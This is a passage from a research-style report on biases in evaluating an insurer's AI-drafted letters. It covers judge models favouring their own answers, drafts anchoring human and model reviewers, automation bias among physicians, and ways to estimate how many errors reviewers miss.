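Such links could make Roytburg's study underestimate the bias. If a judge also favours the control models because they resemble it, subtracting its preference for their answers removes part of the bias from the estimate. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out models from the judge's own family barely changed their results, but that check would not detect a link between models from different developers.

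### What reduces self-preference

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should reason before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, especially in models trained to reason at length. But Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they applied their control. Qwen2.5-14B's remaining preference on MATH500 was 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without it, while on MBPP+ it was 2.5 with reasoning and 6.9 without. In the rubric study, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high only lowered its ratio on IFEval from 1.71 to 1.60. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes judges more accurate in general, so they accept fewer wrong answers from every model, but doesn't make them less biased toward their own.

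Other measures have clearer effects:

- Marking one answer at a time. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference on IFEval when judges compared two answers than when they applied a rubric.
- Using a panel. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2. Much of what remained probably came from errors that the judges shared.
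- Rewriting answers in a common style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers to make them more attractive, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Rewriting would not suit the insurer's explanations, because the insurer wants to grade their wording too. It could work for the reasoning behind a yes/no decision, if someone checked that the substance had not changed.

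Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained two models on the same set of conversations. The models' DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for versions their developers had trained on different data. But the shared training may have made the models more alike without making them fairer. Preference leakage suggests that two such models could still favour each other over a third.

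### Where the findings conflict, and how to settle it

Roytburg and colleagues report that 89.6% of self-preference is poor judging. Pombal and colleagues report that judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the output is their own. Both findings can be true of the same judge. The table shows results from both studies on both scales. "Favoured" means the average probability given to an inferior answer in the first three rows, and the share of failed criteria wrongly passed in the other rows.

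| Judge and task | Own bad answers favoured | Others' bad answers favoured | Ratio | Share explained by poor judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | 37.6% | 32.7% | 1.15 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 1.6 | 63% |
| Qwen 3 235B, IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.3 | 77% |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 | 65% |
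| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20 | 5% |

The rubric study does not match answers question by question, so the last column in its rows is only a rough equivalent. Even so, five of the six rows are compatible with one another. Most wrong approvals would happen regardless of who wrote the answer, but some strong judges also substantially favor their own answers.

The real conflict is over GPT-5 on code, where poor judging explains little of its preference for its own answers, even on tests that both models failed. Two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5's program may fail because GPT-5 misunderstood the problem, and it is likely to repeat that mistake as a judge, while Claude's may fail because of a bug that GPT-5 can see. The high ratio could therefore reflect a repeated misreading rather than favouritism, and matching tests only by whether both programs failed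 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment could do so by varying one feature of a wrong answer at a time. At the insurer, two annotators would first label letters blind. For every letter that the model got wrong, the judge would then grade several explanations separately, with no names attached:

| Explanation of the wrong decision | If the judge passes it as often as its own explanation |
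|---|---|
| Another model's, with a different misreading | General difficulty is enough to explain the errors |
| Another model's, with the same misreading | The judge does not favour its own text |
| The judge's own, reworded by a person | Its exact wording does not matter |
| The same misreading, from a model trained on the judge's outputs | Being the author gives no advantage over being a relative |

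If the judge passes its own explanation more often than another model's explanation with the same misreading, it favours its own text. If it passes those two equally often but passes an explanation with a different misreading less often, it is repeating its own error. The test for preference leakage compares an explanation from the model the judge trained with one from an unrelated model that has the same misreading.

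People, rather than a panel of models, would need to supply the labels and confirm that the explanations are equally bad.

The amount of labelling needed depends on how small a bias the insurer wants to detect. Suppose the judge gives different verdicts on its own explanation and the matched one for 30% of the wrong decisions. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias then requires about 940 wrong decisions. At an error rate of 20%, people would have to label about 4,700 letters to find that many, which would take roughly 860 hours under the blind protocol with two annotators. Detecting a 20-point bias, like Qwen2.5-72B's on MATH500, would require only about 60 wrong decisions, or about 300 letters and 55 hours of labelling.

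## How much of the model's draft survives in the correction

Human labels avoid a judge model's bias toward its own answers, but they can introduce another bias if people make them by correcting a model's drafts. The label then keeps part of the draft, which favors the model that wrote it over any model that would have worded the same answer differently.

### Why people repair a draft

Repairing a draft is usually faster than starting again. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) cites many studies in which translators worked faster with a machine translation to edit. Instructions can also discourage rewriting. For one dataset Toral used, translators were asked to make only the edits needed for acceptable quality. He adds that the draft primes translators, so the edited translation should carry some trace of it.

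In the earlier "storm damage" example, the draft gave the customer the wrong decision, yet its edit rate against the correction was only 25%. A new model that explained the right decision in entirely different words would have an edit rate of around 100%.

### An improvement that the metrics missed

Amazon's translation service has this problem on a large scale because it periodically upgrades its model, but the corrections it has collected are of an older system's drafts. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) examined people's edits to the older system's Hindi translations of 24,220 short English texts. They compared each edited translation with the old draft and with a translation by a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B.

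The post-edits had an average edit rate of 0.426 against the old drafts and 0.517 against the newer model's translations. The post-edit was closer to the old draft for 55.3% of the texts, closer to the newer translation for 23.7%, and equally close to both for the rest.

Dhaipule and colleagues reason that the two distances would be similar if the editors had translated independently. That isn't certain, because an independent translation could also resemble one system more than the other. The comparison included no translations written from scratch. However, the researchers kept only post-edits that modernized the style or tidied the punctuation, which probably excluded drafts that editors accepted unchanged. The full set of post-edits may therefore be even closer to the old system.

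The researchers then trained the newer model on the old post-edits in several ways and tested each version on 5,000 other texts. Their main measure was the share of texts that passed seven checks, which covered legality, markup, terminology, local formats, style, accuracy and fluency. They also compared the translations with post-edits, using edit rate and three other common metrics:

- BLEU measures how many short sequences of words the translation shares with the reference.
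- chrF does the same for short sequences of characters, so it gives some credit for similar word forms.
- COMET is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings from the source, the translation and the reference.

The table shows five of the eight versions. A lower edit rate is better, and higher scores are better on the other metrics.

| Version of the newer model | Change in share passing every check (points) | Edit rate | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
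|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 51.6% | 37.4 | 55.6 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate the post-edits | +1.8 | 50.2% | 45.8 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| Trained to prefer the post-edit to the old draft (DPO) | −0.4 | 50.4% | 39.1 | 56.4 | 83.8 |
| StalePO without its word-by-word limit | +7.4 | 56.8% | 41.0 | 52.3 | 83.1 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 53.5% | 36.4 | 52.2 | 82.9 |

StalePO, the researchers' own method, tends to make both the old draft and its post-edit less likely, especially the draft, while keeping the model close to its own original translations. It increased the share of texts passing every check more than any other version did, but scored lowest of the eight on BLEU, chrF and COMET. Training the model to imitate the post-edits raised BLEU by 8.4 points but hardly raised the pass rate. The BLEU gain is expected, because this version learned to reproduce the kind of text used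 as the reference.

Much of the conflict concerned vocabulary. Amazon's style guide calls for conversational Hindi, such as the English word "enter" written in Hindi script. StalePO followed the guide, but the post-edits often used formal Hindi words, so the metrics counted the recommended words as differences.

However, some of the lower scores may be deserved. The share of texts that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points because the model sometimes oversimplified. The metrics also didn't fully reverse the order of the versions. StalePO without its word-by-word limit had the worst edit rate but the second-best BLEU score, and the COMET scores of all eight versions were within about one point of each other.

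The pass rates come from another judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose because it belongs to a different family from the model under test. Professional translators applied the same seven checks to 2,000 of the English-Hindi texts and found a gain of 13.8 points, close to the judge's 14.9. The results differed more on details such as fluency, where the translators' checks showed a gain of 37.3 points and the judge's showed 16.5, although the judge's figure covers the full set of texts. On English-Turkish, the judge's results showed a gain of 4.6 points, which nobody checked by hand. Amazon withholds the pass rates themselves, so outsiders can't tell how many texts still fail.

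A biased reference doesn't always make a whole ranking less accurate. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built references for an annual translation competition by choosing among the translations of seven models. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references and had the highest chrF score of any system against them, although human judges placed it eighth. Yet when the references were used to rank 30 systems, the ranking's agreement with human judges was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for human translations written from scratch, where 1 means an identical order.

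With that many systems, a bias towards one of them has little effect on the overall ranking. But the insurer compares only two models, and one of them wrote every draft that the labels are based on. The insurer should therefore have reviewers correct the new model's explanations too, and compare how many substantive errors they find in each set.

### What earlier translation studies found

Translation researchers had already spent years comparing post-edits with translations written from scratch. Toral measured lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. In all six of his comparisons, post-edits were 1.2% to 4.8% less varied than translations written from scratch. The machine translations were even less varied.

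Toral's figures also suggest that roughly 19% to 70% of the drafts' loss of variety remained after editing, in the five comparisons where he measured the same systems' drafts before and after. Differences between the translators may explain part of this. In two of the comparisons, the people who translated from scratch were not necessarily professionals, and in the other three they had worked from a different source language.

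Toral notes that earlier studies, mostly by counting mistakes, found post-edits to be as good as fresh translations or better. Less varied wording isn't a mistake, so those counts miss it. A correction can therefore be a good letter for the insurer to send and still be an unfair reference for judging another model's wording.

How much of the draft survives also depends on the text. *DivEMT* (2022) compared post-edits of one system's translations into six languages. Editors changed the Ukrainian translations most and the Dutch and Italian ones least, and the amount of editing correlated poorly with automatic quality scores.

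Errors of meaning can survive too. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten students, most of them trainee translators, worked on German machine translations of English talks. One speaker said, "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean. In the machine translation, "today" described when the speaker was looking. The editor changed four of the seven German words but kept that error, so the result means "I study the chemistry of the seas every day".

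Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which players pass on a whispered message and its errors. They observed that people correcting a sentence miss errors that read smoothly when something else in it more obviously needs fixing. An insurance reviewer could similarly rewrite a clumsy paragraph in a letter and leave the wrong exclusion in it, so heavy editing doesn't guarantee that the letter was carefully checked.

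The same students also made many unnecessary changes. They left only 0.29% of sentences untouched when asked to correct the translations, compared with 26.20% when asked only to mark the wrong words. If the insurer counted every edited explanation as wrong, a model would look almost useless under the first task, while about a quarter of its output would look fine under the second.

Marking also took about a fifth of the time, so the insurer could ask reviewers to mark errors before they start editing. But the students had no way to mark missing words, and a letter that omits a relevant exclusion may contain no wrong words.

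A model can edit nearly every draft it is given and still leave errors in place. When Kanojia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the chosen translations, it rewrote at least 99.5% of the documents under each of the first two sets of instructions. Software had flagged 154 documents as being in the wrong language, and 21 of them were still in the wrong language after editing under one set of instructions and 24 under the other. At most nine of the 154 flags were false alarms.

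### When people see a suggested answer

Wording matters less for the insurer's yes/no decisions. There the question is whether seeing the model's answer changes the reviewer's answer. Experiments can test this by showing suggestions to some people and not to others.

Suggestions looked helpful in an early example. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students sort tweets by the attitude each expressed toward government measures. On tweets that experts had already labelled, the seven students who saw no suggestions were right 71% of the time, while seven who saw suggestions from a small language model were right 91% of the time. The students who saw these suggestions also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.78 compared with 0.48.

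But the model had been trained on those same expert-labelled tweets, so 97% of its suggestions on them were right. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading would have beaten the group's average. Only about two of the 60 test tweets had a wrong suggestion, too few to show whether students would reject wrong suggestions. On tweets it had not seen in training, the model was right about 68% of the time.

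Beck and colleagues found some signs of independent judgement. Students in this group accepted 73% of the suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they didn't grow less critical with practice, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. A third group, which received suggestions from a model that updated as they worked, included one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted nearly everything. The researchers removed that student's labels. An insurer would have to record reviewing times to notice such a reviewer.

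The study supports the idea that a good draft can make a reviewer more accurate. It cannot show what a reviewer does with the insurer's 200 wrong decisions, which are the ones needed to measure the model's errors.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger experiment with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. Participants read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose which themes applied, such as "vaccine hesitancy" or "housing affordability". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, either as a list or as highlighted options.

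The suggestions did not save time. On the New York excerpts, people took an average of 54 seconds per item without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how useful they were. They liked the suggestions, rating them an average of 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. They also felt more confident in their answers, and on the New York excerpts the increases in confidence and in three measures of self-reported understanding were small to medium.

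The labels moved significantly towards the models' suggestions. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate the models, measured performance also rose significantly. The models' answers had not changed, so the whole increase came from the labels.

Such an increase could mean that the suggestions helped people notice themes they would have missed. Because the task was subjective, no answer key could show which set of labels was better. The insurer's decisions have correct answers, and disputed exclusions may be less open to interpretation than themes in a conversation, so the size of the effect may differ. But the experiment shows that a model can score higher simply because the labellers saw its answers.

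The usual safeguards may not reveal that a model's draft has biased its reviewers. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in easy questions to test whether people understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and didn't change significantly when people had suggestions. A reviewer can therefore pay attention, pass such checks, feel more confident and still give labels biased towards the model's answers. Asking reviewers whether the draft influenced them is also unlikely to help much if they mainly see it as useful.

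### Judge models anchor too

Replacing the human reviewer with a judge model doesn't remove anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the task, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave them a score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation, that was chosen at random from below the pass mark.

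Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that Claude passed also fell by 22 percentage points, and the share that GPT-4.1 passed fell by 14 points.

On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it may have been reacting to being told that an earlier version had failed rather than to the number. On a summarization task, the number did make a difference. The experiment never used a passing score, so it can't show whether a passing score would raise a judge's marks as much as a failing one lowers them.

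Kapetanovic and colleagues ran another test, closer to the insurer's decisions, on 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted the items into three categories, and an older model had classified 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 classified 21.62% of those 222 correctly when it didn't see the older model's label, but only 11.26% when it did.

GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the older model for 65.77% of the 222 items when it couldn't see that label, and for 81.53% when it could. Anchoring therefore added about 16 points. Most of the repeated errors were shared errors that would have occurred anyway, so hiding the older model's label removes only the errors that anchoring adds.

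The older model had classified the other 219 items correctly. For these, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label they had chosen. Its accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%, and it switched to the wrong label in 10.18% of the judgements it had got right without a label.

When the judge, GPT-4.1, was told to ignore the earlier verdict, its accuracy on the 219 items was the same whether or not it saw a wrong label. But wrong labels still reduced its success on the 222 harder items from 29.73% to 22.52%, and the instruction didn't reduce their effect on scores in a separate task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the effect on those scores larger.

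The tests of warnings and reasoning used only GPT-4.1, and newer judges may respond differently. An insurer can avoid the problem more simply by leaving the first verdict out of the second judge's prompt.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

The same solution works for human reviewers if they answer before seeing the model's output. The language-learning company Duolingo did this in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and decided what each revealed about the speaker, such as whether they were an adult or a vegetarian. The annotators saw the models' answers only after giving their own.

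Gao and colleagues chose this order because of earlier evidence of anchoring, including the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. They had no comparison group that saw the model's answer first, so their study can't show how much bias this order removed. The model's answer can't directly influence the first answer, because people give theirs before seeing it.

A model can still influence the label indirectly. Duolingo's experts used GPT-4o to find patterns in earlier labels, then wrote more detailed guidelines based on them. The experts reviewed the model's suggestions, but any mistake they overlooked would have reached every annotator. The researchers also favoured sentences where a model disagreed with the original labels, and a senior expert later reviewed some of the remaining disagreements. The final labels are therefore less independent than the annotators' first answers.

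People who answer without seeing the model's draft also lose its benefits. The annotators who made the original labels without a model's help were rarely wrong when they marked an attribute as present, but for most attributes they missed many cases, often about half of those in the revised labels. For example, one annotator overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker is vegetarian.

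These figures probably exaggerate how much people miss, because the sample contained unusually many disputed sentences and the guidelines had changed. They still support the argument that a draft can help a reader notice something they would otherwise miss.

The insurer can keep both benefits if it saves reviewers' first answers, then lets them change their minds after seeing the draft. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of 1,000 letters before seeing the draft, with errors unrelated to the model's. The two disagree on 260 letters, with the reviewer right on 180 and the model on 80. After seeing the model's decisions, the reviewer correctly changes 60 answers and wrongly changes 20.

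| | First answers | Answers after seeing the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Model's measured accuracy | 74% | 82% |
| Measured accuracy after correcting for the reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 86% |

The draft made the reviewer more accurate, so the insurer should use the revised answers for its letters. But it should use the first answers to measure the model. If reviewers reconsider only the letters on which they disagree with the model, every change to a yes/no answer turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the model's score can only rise, however good the reasons for the changes. In the example, correcting for the reviewer's accuracy gives the true 80% only if the insurer uses the first answers.

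This procedure works only if reviewers take the first answer seriously. A reviewer who knows the draft is about to appear may just guess. The insurer could discourage this by asking reviewers to cite the clause behind each decision and by telling them that their first answers count.

The main drawback of answering first is the extra time. If a proper reading takes five minutes and checking a draft takes two, answering first adds ten hours for 200 letters and 50 hours for 1,000. The real difference could be smaller, since the suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment saved no time. Drafts are more likely to save time on the explanations, because people have to write those, and drafts saved translators time in the studies that Toral cites.

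The original collection in Duolingo's project held about 195,000 texts, but Gao and colleagues had the budget to carefully relabel only about 3,000 for some attributes and 2,362 for others. They had one main annotator per language, so they could not measure how often two people would agree. An insurer with a similar budget would have to choose between a second reader for each letter and a larger sample.

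## How many errors reviewers miss, and how to estimate them

An insurer that scores its model from reviewers' corrections counts every draft letter they leave unchanged as correct. If the model makes the wrong decision in 200 of 1,000 letters, and reviewers miss 40% of those errors and wrongly change 2% of the 800 correct decisions, they fix 120 errors and introduce 16. The 864 letters they leave unchanged count as correct, so the model's measured accuracy is 86.4% instead of 80%.

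Of those 864 unchanged decisions, 80 are wrong, or about one in eleven. Before the review, one in five was wrong, so a reviewer's acceptance is only weak evidence that a decision is right. Reviewers leave 98% of right decisions and 40% of wrong ones unchanged, so they are only about 2.5 times as likely to accept a right decision as a wrong one. They are 30 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

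The number of changes doesn't reveal how many errors there were. If reviewers still spoil 2% of right decisions, they would also make 136 changes to the work of a model that is right 88% of the time, provided they caught every error. They would make the same number for a model that is right 70% of the time if they missed 59% of its errors. To tell these cases apart, the insurer needs to know how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake:

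true accuracy = (measured accuracy − miss rate) / (1 − miss rate − wrong-change rate)

In the example, (0.864 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.02) gives the true 0.80.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer without the checking it needs. Medical researchers measure it by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with the original recommendations and 73.3% in the group with the altered ones, a difference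 of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 points on the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors. The trial had no group without AI advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

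In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions before seeing any advice. They then saw answers from CORA, an AI system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions.

According to the reported counts, CORA was also wrong in 92 of the decisions, and the physicians' final answers were wrong in 61 of those (66%). In 44 of the 61, the physician's first answer had been wrong too, so resisting CORA's advice would have prevented only the other 17 errors, where the physician changed a right answer to a wrong one. An insurer with similar reviewers would gain more from teaching them the policy than from warning them about the model. However, these physicians answered before seeing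 CORA's advice, and a reviewer who sees the model's draft first may never reach the right answer independently.

Citations seemed to make wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The samples are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the insurer's drafts carry the same risk, since a draft can cite a real clause but misstate its meaning.

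Some studies of pathologists report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with 25% as the threshold. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which, out of 5,264 observations, 12 (0.2%) were cases of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

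But the AI's prediction in the lung trial was wrong only 120 times, so the 12 cases are 10% of those in which such harm was possible. The 10% leaves out cases the pathologist would have gotten wrong without the AI, so the full miss rate may be higher. At the insurer, the 80 missed errors are 8% of all letters but 40% of the wrong decisions, and the insurer needs the 40% figure to correct its score.

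### What changes the miss rate

Training alone does not prevent automation bias. All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but the errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

Warnings attached to individual answers have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw a traffic-light signal for each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

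The light's colour depended on the average rating of three models from different families. Physicians may therefore have used it to decide which recommendations to doubt, rather than becoming more careful in general. That is fine for treating patients, but it is a problem when their reviews are used as labels, because if all three models make the same error, the light will be green and the reviewer's acceptance will partly repeat the models' rating.

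Giving reviewers more time may reduce the size of their errors more than the number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further from the truth. The study had too few such cases for a statistical test.

The effort of making a correction also affects how many errors reviewers miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 crowdworkers checked suggested values for carbon emissions against tables in company reports. When participants had to enter the right value for every error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

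This finding suggests a problem with part of the record-keeping described earlier. If the insurer's reviewers must explain every change but can accept a draft with one click, they will be more tempted to accept. The insurer could ask reviewers to cite the relevant clause in both cases, so that accepting a decision takes about as much work as changing it.

The miss rate may also depend on who reviews the letters. In the same experiment, participants who were more sceptical of AI when surveyed a week before the task caught more errors, and attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors. The researchers couldn't assign people their attitudes, so this doesn't prove that making a reviewer more sceptical would help, but it suggests that an insurer should measure each reviewer's miss rate separately.

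Explanations of AI advice can help or harm reviewers. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with AI advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. An explanation probably helps when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as a policy date or a quoted definition.

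### Whether experts still improve on strong models

Human review makes sense as a source of labels only if reviewers know better than the model often enough, which is no longer certain for strong models.

*AI Consilium* summarizes three randomized trials in medicine. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, GPT-4 helped physicians make decisions about patient care, but they took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone. The third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither was shown to be better than the AI alone.

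In its 2025 work on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve models' answers by rewriting them. Physicians improved answers from September 2024 models but, on average, did not improve those from April 2025 models.

Chanda and colleagues' counts suggest how this happens. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians were right on 31 decisions that CORA got wrong, and wrong on 67 that it got right. This could happen even if they were careful, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so they had far more opportunities to reject a right answer than a wrong one.

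The same arithmetic applies to the insurer as its model improves. The table assumes its reviewers still miss 40% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions.

| True accuracy | Errors fixed, of 1,000 letters | Right decisions spoiled | Share of changes that are mistakes | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 16 | 12% | 86.4% |
| 95% | 30 | 19 | 39% | 95.1% |
| 98% | 12 | 20 | 62% | 96.8% |

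When the model is 95% accurate, the two kinds of reviewer error almost cancel out and the score is nearly right. At 98%, the score is too low, and most changes make the letter worse. A change is therefore strong evidence of an error only when the model makes many errors. If the model is very accurate, the insurer should have a second person check the changes before using them as labels.

These trials compare average scores, and an expert who does no better on average may still catch a rare error that would cause serious harm. The insurer might accept 20 needless changes to wording or minor payments if the same review stopped one wrongful refusal of a large claim. But it should not count every change as a model error.

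### Strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers also differ in what they count as an error. If one reviewer changes 30% of drafts and another 10%, the first may be stricter, be better at finding errors, or have received worse drafts.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjust for strictness with a many-facet Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It estimates how likely a rater is to give a score *k* rather than the score just below it:

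log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for score *k*

Each rater has their own thresholds, which capture habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. If reviewers can only accept or change a draft, and everyone applies one criterion, the formula reduces to

log(chance of accepting / chance of changing) = quality − severity

A reviewer of average severity (0) has a 73% chance of accepting a draft of quality 1. A strict reviewer (1) has a 50% chance of accepting it, and a lenient one (−1) has an 88% chance. If the insurer gave all of its old model's letters to the lenient reviewer and all of its new model's letters to the strict one, the models' acceptance rates would differ by about 38 percentage points even if every letter had quality 1.

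Unless some letters go to more than one reviewer, the insurer can't use the calculation to tell a strict reviewer from one who got bad drafts. At least two raters had scored 371 of the news summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed, using the same criteria. The raters' agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Even on factual accuracy, 22.6% of the paired scores differed by more than one point on the seven-point scale. Kappa was low partly because most scores were close to the top of the scale.

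The adjustment measures each reviewer's severity against the other reviewers', so it can't detect an error that they all miss.

Fluent, confident wording is one reason a whole group may miss the same errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer assertively or cautiously and had crowdworkers mark the errors. The researchers then annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Inattention alone doesn't explain this, since in an earlier part of the study more than 97% of the workers' ratings correctly marked down answers that belonged to a different question.

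Those models are now old, and the researchers' own labels were imperfect. But newer models write at least as fluently, and citations seem to have had a similar effect on the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. The insurer could test for this effect by having reviewers check the same wrong decision in confident and hesitant wording.

A reviewer's standard can also change during the work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often work them out by grading. A reviewer who decides at letter 300 that every refusal must name a clause has judged the first 299 by a different rule. The insurer can check for drift by slipping some early letters back into the queue near the end and comparing the two decisions on each.

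### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the miss rate is to add errors whose location the insurer already knows, called seeded errors. The physician trials work this way. The insurer could do so during normal review:

1. Collect letters whose right decision two blind annotators have already established.
2. Attach a wrong draft to each one.
3. Mix these letters into the ordinary queue without marking them.
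4. Count how many of the wrong drafts the reviewers correct.
5. Remove the letters before anything goes to a customer, and leave them out of the model's score.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated miss rate is 40%. Someone else then examines the 136 changes the reviewers made to ordinary letters and finds that 120 fixed real errors. If the reviewers also caught 60% of the real errors, those letters contained 120 / 0.60 = 200 errors.

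With 50 seeds, chance could move the catch rate by about 14 points in either direction, so the estimated number of errors could fall between about 160 and 260. With 200 seeds, the range narrows to about 180 to 225. Reviewers can split those seeds among themselves, but an insurer that wants a separate miss rate for each reviewer will need many more.

Seeds that are too easy to catch cause a bigger problem. If reviewers catch 90% of the seeds but only 60% of the model's own errors, the insurer will estimate that there were 120 / 0.90 = 133 errors and that the model is right 87% of the time. Invented errors, such as a date in the wrong century, are likely to be too easy. Real mistakes by the current model or an earlier version are better, as long as blind annotators found them. If the insurer used only mistakes that its reviewers had caught before, it would again select the easy ones.

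The share of seeds also matters, because reviewers who find an error in every second letter may look harder than they would in an ordinary week. In the two trials with ChatGPT, half of the cases contained errors, and physicians who noticed this may have become more suspicious. Adding 50 seeds to 1,000 letters raises the share of wrong drafts from 20% to about 24%, an increase reviewers are less likely to notice.

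### Comparing two reviewers

The insurer can also estimate the missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same letters separately. Suppose the first finds 120 errors and the second finds 110, of which 66 are the same. The first reviewer therefore found 66 of the second's 110 errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all errors, there were 120 / 0.60 = 200:

estimated errors = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors / errors found by both

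Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark a first catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. The two reviewers together found 164 different errors, so an estimated 36 escaped both.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find. The table shows how the estimate changes with the overlap when the true number of errors is 200.

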